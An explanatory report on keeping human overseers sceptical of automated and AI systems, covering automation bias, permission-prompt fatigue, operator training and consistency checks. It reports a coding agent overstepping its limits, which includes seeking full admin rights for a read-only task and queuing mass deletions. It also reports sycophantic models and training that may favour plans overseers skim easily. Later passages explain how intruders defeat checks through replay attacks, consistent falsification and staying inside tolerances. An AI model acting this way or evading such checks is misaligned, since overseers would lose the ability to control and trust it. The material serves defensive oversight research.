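Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate overall, because the software was usually right and they agreed with it more often. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, about the same as the chatbot group. If an intruder controls the software, the cases that matter most are those where the person was right at first and the software was wrong. In those cases, people with the chatbot gave up their own answer 89% of the time.

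The comparison between the chatbot and the dashboard is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues report tests only for differences across all three groups. Judging by the published averages and spreads, a gap as large as the one between 29% and 11% would occur by chance about 15% of the time, while a gap as large as the one between 57% and 11% would very rarely occur by chance. The published test statistic for this measure is more than three times as large as it should be for 57 people with these scores, possibly because the analysis treated several answers from each person as independent.

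The chatbot group rated their explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90), but the groups differed less in how well they thought they understood the software (3.78 against 3.68). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a coherent account in plain language hides uncertainty that raw figures leave visible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Dykstra adds that human colleagues hedge, or admit that they don't know, in ways that others learn to read. Current AI systems sound about equally sure whether or not they have good grounds, so an operator cannot rely on tone as a warning.

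### Answers that fit the person asking

A language model's answer depends partly on how someone words the question and what they have already said, whereas a gauge shows the same level to everyone who reads it. Developers also commonly train these models on people's ratings, which rewards answers that people like.

Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which sycophantic models, which tend to agree with the user, endorsed users more often than human judges did in the same situations. Users still preferred these models and trusted them more than less agreeable ones. In a control room, an operator who asks whether a bad reading is just a faulty sensor may be more likely to be told that it is than one who asks whether somebody has tampered with it. If so, the AI's agreement partly reflects the operator's first guess, and the operator should not count it as a second opinion.

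Training may also adapt an AI to its overseers as a group. Suppose operators approve 90% of plans written confidently and 80% of plans that list their own doubts, whether or not the plans are sound. Training that rewards approval will then favour confident plans, although nobody asked for them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, their approvals enter the training data, and the next version produces more of it.

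The evidence is weakest for this part of the comparison with a gauge. The research on sycophancy concerns ordinary users, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no data showing that an agent's style has changed because its overseers were tired. They propose measuring whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue. This could help fill a gap in the cockpit and reactor experiments, where the false readings were planned in advance and did not respond to the operator.

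### Summaries in place of the evidence

A summary leaves things out, and a reader cannot tell from the summary alone whether the missing parts mattered. If the reader asks the AI that wrote it whether it omitted anything, the answer comes from the same suspect system. The original evidence may still exist, but people who receive the summary may not have access to it or may see no reason to look.

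In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. According to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, The Indian Express' account of CNN's findings, an analyst had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report.

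Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. By then, service members were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

The people planning the operation received a finished report in a familiar format, which would not have shown them that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest. Officials caught the error only just in time, through an independent check that went back to evidence the AI had not produced.

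CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that it is also unclear which checks the report had passed, or whether the analyst knew about the mistake. A human analyst working alone can misread a manifest too. As far as anyone has reported, the mistake was not deliberate, but someone who wanted to cause a confrontation would also have needed a false conclusion to reach people who had not seen the evidence behind it.

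Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's behalf, can separate people from the evidence in another way. Developers usually review the finished code, but it doesn't record everything the agent did while writing it. An agent may have deleted data or opened a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents, and only 41 reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

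### Work that outruns review

An operator who checks a tank at random times has a fair chance of interrupting an attack that takes an hour. An AI agent can do serious damage much faster. Suppose a harmful action takes 30 seconds and the operator checks at random, every two hours on average. By the formula used earlier for random checks, the operator has about a 0.4% chance of checking while the action is under way. For a 90% chance, the operator would have to check every 13 seconds on average.

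*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against agents. Stopping an agent is little use once it has done something irreversible, and the problem is worse when several agents act together.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. In a separate, long-running session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

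An automated check blocked both actions, so neither did any damage. Anthropic published the examples to promote that check, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Anthropic doesn't suggest that an intruder was involved. The examples show that an agent can go well beyond its instructions without being attacked, and that a single action can be very large.

People are also supervising more agents at once. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

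Companies can deal with the speed problem by making the agent show a permission prompt and wait for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This gives the user time to check each action, but the user may have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because if 99% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all commands. Measuring whether people notice the dangerous commands requires knowing which ones are dangerous.

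Anthropic had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about the prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was testing blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not depend on session length.

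The experiment was large, but a company selling the automated check funded and published it. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than developers normally would. If the company running the sessions did not randomize when the dangerous prompt appeared, some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers with long sessions and those with short ones. Even so, 17% is a low rate for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

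Wu and colleagues found similar habits when they asked 203 developers about their own behaviour. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this than the rest (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.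 These results cast doubt on the idea that awareness alone makes people careful, but they cannot show that it makes people careless, because the survey covers volunteers at a single point in time.

The prompts that ask users to approve an agent's actions are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who sees only a script's name has little basis for deciding whether to approve it. In Wu's survey, developers who routinely looked at the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and the reading of sensitive files.

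### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight takes knowledge of the task, a current picture of what the agent is doing and the will to question it. Applying Bainbridge's irony, they argue that these abilities fade as the agent takes over the work. They add that a stream of approvals dulls attention and that the feedback loop through training can make the decline worse. They conclude that developers should take the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of agents.

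Their paper presents no new data. Its central claim combines a loss of attention over a session, which rest should reverse, with a loss of skill over months or years, which rest would not reverse.

The data on permission prompts support the claim about attention. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the same problem. Supervision is also tiring. In Wu's survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervising activities very or extremely demanding.

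None of these approval studies followed the same people for long enough to show a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research on critical thinking and on weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, which they describe as initial evidence. That research does not measure whether people become worse at overseeing agents.

Some of the approval data are evidence against a general loss of judgement. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People who had lost the ability or the will to question an agent would presumably accept its plans too. These users seem to save their scrutiny for questions they can understand and have reason to care about. Similarly, in the heart-sound trial, which covered only 40 recordings, the physicians' own judgement held up even though they stopped acting on it.

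Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work alone more often but also interrupted it more often, so experience did not simply make them passive. They may have learned where to look for problems, or interrupting may be the only way they can object now that they have stopped answering prompts.

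Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents keep changing. The first reply is persuasive, but some users interrupt agents more as they gain experience, which suggests that some adaptation is already happening.

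Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is to move most approvals from people to the automated check. By Anthropic's own figures, this would catch far more dangerous commands, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It also leaves users with less practice at reviewing commands and with another AI to trust. In the experiment, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so a tired reviewer would have caught few of the check's mistakes. When the check handles approvals, the commands it wrongly allows run without a prompt to the user.

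## Training operators to stay sceptical

Trainers have three separate aims: operators should know how the system may fail, experience it failing, and be able to work without it. The aims are separate because an operator can know about a possible failure without having seen one, or can have seen one and still be unable to do the job alone.

Knowledge is the easiest thing to give operators, but on its own it has achieved little. Some of the Volvo drivers crashed despite instructions about their car's limits, and teaching Skitka's students about commission errors prevented only some of those errors.

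### Practice with an aid that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested whether experiencing an aid's failures has any effect beyond being told that it can fail. They analysed results from 23 engineering students who supervised the simulated space capsule used in Manzey's other studies. All the students were told that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, one group's aid handled all ten faults correctly, while the other group's gave no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure the second group noticed, the experimenters had them record every fault and gave them feedback on what they had missed.

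In the test that followed, the aid was right about nine faults in a row and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not react before the fault became critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The groups were tiny (the percentages imply about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had experienced missed alarms had also been checking more while no alarm was on, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

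When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to react in time). The first group had apparently learned as much from one missed alarm during the test as the second had from the training. Operators often get that second chance when faults are accidental, but a saboteur may need only one missed alarm to succeed.

For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from each group. Practice with missing alarms had led students to look at the readings when the aid was silent, but not to check its diagnoses more carefully.

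Training with wrong diagnoses also gave only narrow protection. In an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, students who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely, than students who had only heard that it might fail. But they did not look at the readings any more often when the aid showed no fault.

In another experiment, 45 people each trained for three and a half hours with an aid that always worked, one that made wrong diagnoses, or one that missed faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid made a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to distrust the aid's silence but trust its diagnoses, which had never been wrong during training. Trust also differed between the groups after training, but these differences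 disappeared during the three-hour test.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each one can fail. This is practical for accidental faults, because engineers can list an aid's functions. It is less reassuring against an adversary, who can look for a failure the training left out.

Seeing an aid give one wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to follow the next. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the second of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues mentioned earlier, which involved 88 students. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. With only 11 errors in total, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

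Some of these students worked with the aid for two hours after the early failure. Their trust slowly recovered, but they kept checking more thoroughly than students who had not seen a failure, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92%. Training may therefore make operators check more without leaving them permanently distrustful. But the early failure came at most about two hours before the final one, so the experiment cannot show whether training would still help a year later.

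### Eight air traffic controllers

Those students were learning about accidental failures. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested a half-day course on deliberate failures with eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers. The simulated attacks exploited ADS-B, a system with known security weaknesses that aircraft use to broadcast their own positions. An aircraft might appear twice, ignore instructions, stand still for a few seconds, turn without being asked, or send a false altitude, speed or emergency code.

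Each of the eight controllers did three 25-minute runs, the first for practice. Before the second, they had a short briefing on the kinds of attack, and before the third, they watched an animated video showing how each attack would look. The average score rose from −390.9 in the second run to −198.5 in the third, and seven controllers improved. No control group did the third run without the video, so Hagl and colleagues credit the improvement to practice, the video or both. The attacks also occurred at random, so the third run may have been easier for some controllers.

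Every score was still negative. A correct report earned up to 100 points, while a wrong report or a missed attack lost up to 100. The researchers reduced the penalties for attacks that were hard to identify, then divided the total by the number of attacks. If the scoring worked as they describe, a controller who reported nothing could not have scored below −100, so the averages must include many wrong reports, such as reporting a genuine aircraft as fake or naming the wrong kind of attack.

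Much of the improvement may also have come from fewer wrong reports. Catching every attack immediately, instead of missing every one, would add only about 100 points, while the average gain was 192. Fewer wrong reports would be a benefit, given the problems false alarms cause operators. But the paper does not count caught attacks and wrong reports separately, so we can't tell how much better the controllers became at detecting attacks.

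### Known events and unforeseen ones

The controllers' video covered six kinds of attack, and any other kind would have been new to them. Nystad, at the Halden laboratory, distinguishes training for standard events from training for unforeseen ones. For standard events, operators practise a procedure on an emergency that the trainers have defined in advance. This helps in a real emergency to the extent that it resembles the one they practised. For unforeseen events, each exercise is unique. The trainer acts as a coach, and operators move from emergency procedures to more general guidelines so that they learn to handle situations they have not met before.

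Nystad connects this second approach with adaptive expertise, a theory that Hatano and Inagaki published in 1986. It combines three abilities, which the example of a filling tank can illustrate:

- **Understanding the domain.** The operator knows that the level must rise if petrol is flowing in and none is flowing out.
- **Monitoring one's own thinking.** The operator notices that they have been assuming the level gauge is right.
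- **Adapting to new situations.** If the procedure depends on the doubtful gauge, the operator finds another way to measure the level.

An operator with these abilities could question a false reading without having practised that particular attack. Nystad also recommends short crew meetings during an incident, where everyone reports what they have noticed and the crew agrees on its immediate goals. Such a meeting could reveal that two people are looking at contradictory readings.

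Drills are still useful because pilots have no time to work out a new strategy when a terrain alarm sounds. Pilots also had no agreed response to false collision alerts because there was no checklist for them. It seems sensible to drill responses where a delay could kill people and to use unforeseen exercises where operators have time to think. But Nystad's presentation includes no results comparing the two approaches, so the case for unforeseen exercises is mainly theoretical.

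Some university courses teach students how false readings arise. *Nuclear Cybersecurity Education*, by Smith, Zerphy and colleagues, describes courses built around a simulated nuclear plant developed by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Unlike working operators, students can see the plant's true state alongside the operator's display, and watch an attack make the two differ. At Lancaster University, 122 computing students had to design a stealthy attack and then show that their own software could detect it. At Ontario Tech University, instructors launched unannounced attacks. Surveys there recorded gains in students' understanding but did not measure whether a working operator would notice a false reading.

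### Planted threats in airport screening

One of the Swedish controllers said it was hard to stay vigilant at work for attacks that almost never happen. In the simulator, though, each new aircraft had a 40% chance of being part of an attack. Airport baggage screeners have the same difficulty, because almost no bag contains a bomb or a gun. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss targets much more often when targets are rare.

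Many airports respond with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a weapon or other banned item to the picture of a real bag. A message then tells the screener either that the item they reported was a test or that they missed a test item. Planted images make targets more common and give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

Rarity affects detection partly by changing how readily people report a target. When targets are more common, people accept weaker evidence, so they catch more threats but also stop more harmless bags. The next table shows this for a hypothetical screener whose ability to tell threats from harmless bags stays the same. In this example, the evidence from threats and from harmless bags follows two bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart.

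| How readily the screener reports a threat | Threats caught | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 50% | 2% |
| Fairly readily | 69% | 7% |
| Very readily | 84% | 16% |

A rise in detection therefore doesn't prove that screeners have become better at recognising threats. An airport would also need to look at false alarms. An extra false alarm in baggage screening usually means searching a bag by hand, but in a control room it could mean stopping the plant.

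Planted cases would keep control-room operators from learning through experience that suspicion is pointless. The vigilant operator in the earlier example, who faced one compromised shift in 10,000, had suspicions that were correct less than 0.2% of the time. If trainers planted a falsified reading in one shift in 50 and the operator caught 90% of them, about 27% of the operator's suspicions would be correct, and the operator would catch about four planted readings a year.

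The plant would also have a record of how well its operators detect false readings. It would need to combine results from many operators, because someone who catches only 70% of planted readings would still catch all four in a year about a quarter of the time. Airports have far more data, but its quality is also a research question. Buser's dissertation, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, includes a study of the data's reliability and validity.

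Applying the method to falsified readings raises two problems. An X-ray machine can remove a planted image as soon as the screener answers, but a fake normal reading in a working plant could hide a real fault. Trainers would have to use a simulator, recorded data, or readings that could be briefly wrong without causing harm. An intruder could also use the training software to falsify readings.

Operators might also assume that every falsified reading is a test. In the example, they would be right about 199 times in 200, so they would need a rule to treat each one as real until someone outside the control room confirmed it was a test.

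Trainers would also need to vary the planted readings. *Relative Prevalence*, a study of visual search, found that performance suffers when people look for two kinds of target and one is more common than the other. If trainers planted only frozen level readings, operators might become worse at noticing other falsifications. The experiments with diagnostic aids suggest the same risk, since practice with missing alarms did not protect against wrong diagnoses.

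The method may work better for AI agents than for tank gauges. A permission prompt, like a bag at a security checkpoint, requires a decision, and the software can block a planted dangerous command even if the user approves it. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command to measure its testers rather than train them, so it doesn't show whether regular planted commands, with feedback, would stop refusal rates from falling during a session.

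### Working without the system

An operator who suspects a display but cannot run the plant without it has little choice but to go on using it. Manual skill lets operators act on their doubts. It may also help them to form doubts, because people who have run a process by hand know how it should respond. Such knowledge alerted the operator in Halden's pilot study.

Automation can erode some of these skills more than others. A German study of chemical and pharmaceutical production, which combined 21 interviews with a survey of 210 people, found that skill loss due to automation was a problem there too. The consequences were mostly economic, though some incidents could have affected workers. The skills that mattered included operating the plant by hand, knowledge of the process and the particular plant, and a calm, curious attitude. Interviews and surveys can show that people see a problem,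 but they do not measure how much skill anyone has lost.

The experiment described earlier, with 56 engineering students and three kinds of aid, did measure it by having the students work without any aid at the end. Those whose aid had carried out repairs had not improved at controlling a faulty system by hand, whereas the others had. All the groups kept their ability to diagnose faults. The students had used the aids for only a few hours, so the result is weak evidence about skills over a career, but it suggests that people lose practice mainly in the tasks that the automation performs.

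Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Analysts later worried that Airbus's automation had protected pilots so well that their flying skills had declined. The crew also faced a confusing burst of alerts, so we cannot tell from this crash how much of the failure was due to lost skill.

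Van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need simulator training with equipment and automation failures even when AI supports the automation. For an operator whose AI summarises the plant's logs, the equivalent of manual practice would be to diagnose some problems from the logs without the AI's summaries. Regular practice takes time, and doing it on a live plant gives up the protection of working automation, which is a good reason to use a simulator.

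### Patriot and Aegis

Training also depends on what an organisation expects its operators to do. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify a target and fire without human input, although a person can stop them. They also have similar manual and semi-automatic modes, so they differ mainly in how the two services use them.

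Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target, so requiring human approval had not produced an independent judgement. An official review blamed a series of human and technical failures, including Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software.

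The Navy gives people a larger part in the decision. On Aegis, several trained sailors help identify a target, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones may be faulty, and tells crews to check independently by sending aircraft to look if they can. But if time is short and no correct response arrives, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew may have to act on the most dangerous interpretation even when it doubts its equipment.

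In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that people trained to be sceptical of a system can misread it under extreme stress. The case is weaker evidence about the training itself, because the manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown.

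Neither case involved an intruder, and a few accidents in different wars cannot show which service's approach is safer. The comparison does identify decisions that training cannot make for an operator, such as which mode is the default, how many people identify a target, and what the crew must do when there is no time to check. Someone who falsified a Patriot display would benefit from operators who approve quickly. On a ship following the 1991 manual, an intruder might only need to block a friendly aircraft's reply until time ran out.

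## Displays and procedures that help operators check

Even a well-trained operator needs enough time to check a reading and something to check it against. Designers can help by changing the display, the order of work or the equipment around the suspect system. A design that works well against accidental faults may be useless against an intruder, depending on where its information comes from.

### Confidence figures

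Operators can learn from an aid's overall reliability how often it is right, but not which of its answers to doubt. A confidence display shows the estimated chance that each answer is right. If these estimates are accurate, about 60 of every 100 diagnoses marked "60%" will be right.

Suppose an aid chooses between two possible diagnoses each time. It marks 80% of its diagnoses as 99% certain and the rest as 60% certain, and both figures are accurate. The operator also has an independent gauge that is right 80% of the time. The aid is right about 91% of the time overall, so an operator who knows only that figure should always follow the aid, and will make about 9 mistakes in 100 diagnoses. An operator who sees the confidence figures can follow the gauge whenever the aid marks a diagnosis as 60% certain, and will make about 5.

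Skitka's students used such figures well on paper, but they knew the figures were accurate. An operator can't tell from the screen whether the figures are accurate.

The main objection to confidence displays is that a saboteur who supplies a wrong diagnosis can also show 99% confidence in it. In the example, an honest aid shows 99% for 80% of its diagnoses, while a saboteur would show it every time. High confidence is therefore very slight evidence for sabotage rather than against it. An operator who had put the chance of sabotage at 1% should raise it to about 1.25% on seeing the high figure.

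The display is still worth having because the objection doesn't apply to accidental faults, which are far more common. A low figure is also useful in a system that may be compromised. An intruder might fake one to make the operator doubt a correct answer, but an operator who responds with an independent check loses little.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm indicates how likely a fault is, for example by marking it as possible or probable. Suppose a plant has 100 alarms a month, 10 of them real, and its operators have time to investigate 20. If all the alarms look alike, the operators will find about two real faults. If the system marks 20 alarms as probable and eight of those are real, the operators will find eight by investigating those 20. At Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, a reliable grading might have shown the operators where to start.

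*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies on using AI in equipment that controls physical processes. It warns that alarm errors from AI distract operators and can cause needless downtime. In its example of an AI that predicts generator failures, false alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

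An intruder can exploit the grades by marking a real alarm as merely possible. This is harder to notice than deleting the alarm, because nothing is missing from the list. Operators could investigate some low-grade alarms at random, but they would then have fewer investigations left for higher-grade ones. If they used four of their 20 investigations this way, they would have only a 5% chance of checking any particular low-grade alarm, and would find about 1.5 fewer real faults a month.

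### Handing tasks back

Designers can also try to keep operators attentive by occasionally returning an automated task to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. Midway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

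During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at catching the automation's failures. Both groups that then had ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more afterward. In the group where only the poor monitors switched, some of the improvement could be chance, because people selected for a bad score tend to do better next time. That can't explain the improvement in the group where everyone switched. Parasuraman and colleagues followed participants for only 40 minutes after the switch, so the experiment doesn't show how often operators would need to repeat the manual control.

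Some carmakers use a harsher version, which takes the automation away from drivers who don't supervise it. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent and suspended the steering aid for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and in April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

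If someone has compromised the automation but not the gauges, a period of manual control interrupts the attack and may reveal that the plant behaves differently when the automation is off. If the gauges are false, operators will steer by them and may trust them more afterward. A saboteur who knows when manual periods are scheduled can wait for them to end. The suspect software shouldn't decide when to hand over a task, because an intruder could use it to give an operator more work at the worst moment.

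Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who supervise AI agents follow a similar rotation, alternating between doing a task with the AI and without it. This would also preserve the skills they need if they have to switch the AI off.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is to make operators record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

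According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three such designs failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were least effective among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound trial either.

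Operators may also resist these procedures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. It therefore makes sense to require a prior judgement only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

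Recording operators' first answers is still useful, because their disagreements with the AI can then be counted. Such a count could have revealed the AI's failure in the heart-sound trial. Software outside the suspect AI could keep the count and alert a colleague when disagreements become much more frequent. The count is informative only if operators base their first answers on evidence that the AI hasn't selected or summarised.

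Mitchell and colleagues propose that, before an AI agent takes an action with serious consequences, the person could choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. They also suggest that the agent could present related changes together, so that the person can judge them as a whole. Reviewers could compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. Reviewers could also ask the agent to summarise a file they have deleted, to see whether it says that it can't.

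These are proposals rather than results. Comparison with the log is the most promising when an agent may be pursuing its own aim, provided the agent cannot edit the log. CISA recommends recording an AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would make the agent's actions easier to trace. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what people will inspect could hide problems elsewhere, so reviewers should choose some log entries at random.

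People may skip these checks if they take too much effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. Designers therefore need to make checks easy as well as informative.

### Checking a tank with arithmetic

Physical laws provide some cheap checks. Liquid that flows into a tank must either stay there or flow out, so the two flows determine how fast the level should change. If *Q*in is the inflow and *Q*out the outflow, both in cubic metres per hour, and *A* is the area of the tank's floor in square metres, then over *t* hours the level should rise by

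(*Q*in − *Q*out)*t* / *A*

A tank display can help operators notice a false reading or a leak by drawing the level calculated from the flows beside the level from the gauge. Suppose a straight-sided tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, with 300 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 200 flowing out. The tank gains 100 cubic metres an hour, so its level should rise by 50 centimetres an hour. If the gauge level doesn't move, at least one reading is false or liquid is escaping somewhere. Engineers call the practice of building physical constraints into displays ecological interface design.

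Even uncompromised meters have some error, so the check needs some tolerance. If each flow meter may be wrong by 1%, the calculated level can drift by up to 2.5 centimetres an hour. Suppose the display raises an alarm when the two levels differ by more than 10 centimetres plus 2.5 for every hour since the transfer began. A frozen gauge would then trigger the alarm after about 13 minutes. At Buncefield the displayed level did not change for two and a half hours before petrol spilled.

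The next table shows the readings after one hour in five cases. The actual inflow in every case is 300 cubic metres an hour.

| What is happening | Inflow shown | Outflow shown | Rise the flows require | Rise shown | Does the check raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings are true | 300 | 200 | 50 cm | 50 cm | No |
| The level reading is frozen | 300 | 200 | 50 cm | 0 cm | Yes |
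| The readings are true, but 100 cubic metres an hour leak out | 300 | 200 | 50 cm | 0 cm | Yes |
| An intruder freezes the level and lowers the inflow reading | 200 | 200 | 0 cm | 0 cm | No |
| An intruder replays readings from an idle hour | 0 | 0 | 0 cm | 0 cm | No |

A frozen gauge and a leak look the same in this check, so the operator cannot use it to tell which one has occurred. But stopping the inflow is a sensible response to either, and the operator can do it before finding the cause.

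The last two rows are consistent falsifications, in which the false readings obey the physical law, so the check does not detect them. In a replay attack, an intruder records normal readings and shows them later, and they fit together because they were once true. An operator who knows that a delivery is under way might still wonder why the inflow reading is zero. Lowering the inflow reading to 200 is harder to notice, because the tank appears to be in use, with a steady level, while its true level rises by half a metre an hour.

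An intruder might also stay just inside the tolerance. If the check restarted every hour, they could hide 12 centimetres of rise each hour, or 1.2 metres over a ten-hour transfer. Keeping a running total from the start of the transfer would expose this within about an hour and a half.

The check therefore makes an attack harder, because the intruder must falsify several readings consistently. Each further connection between readings adds to the work. The Halden operator noticed a frozen pressure reading because it didn't fit what other parts of the plant were doing. But if the control system does the arithmetic, an intruder in that system may falsify the result. The operator can avoid this by doing the sum on paper or on a separate computer, and by taking at least one measurement from outside the system. If the company at the other end of the pipeline says it is pumping 300 cubic metres an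 hour while the control room shows 200, the mismatch reveals the falsification.

### Separate instruments and people in the plant

A separately wired instrument has its own sensor, cable and display. As the earlier calculation showed, even a fairly inaccurate independent source can reduce the risk of a hidden fault more than any number of screens that share one channel.

A separate instrument also has to work. The high-level switch at Buncefield didn't depend on the gauge, but it wasn't working on the night of the explosion. If a backup fails once every ten years on average and technicians test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5% of the time, because each failure lasts half a year on average before anyone finds it. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%. An intruder could still disable the backup just after a test and leave it disabled until the next one, so some tests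 should come at unpredictable times.

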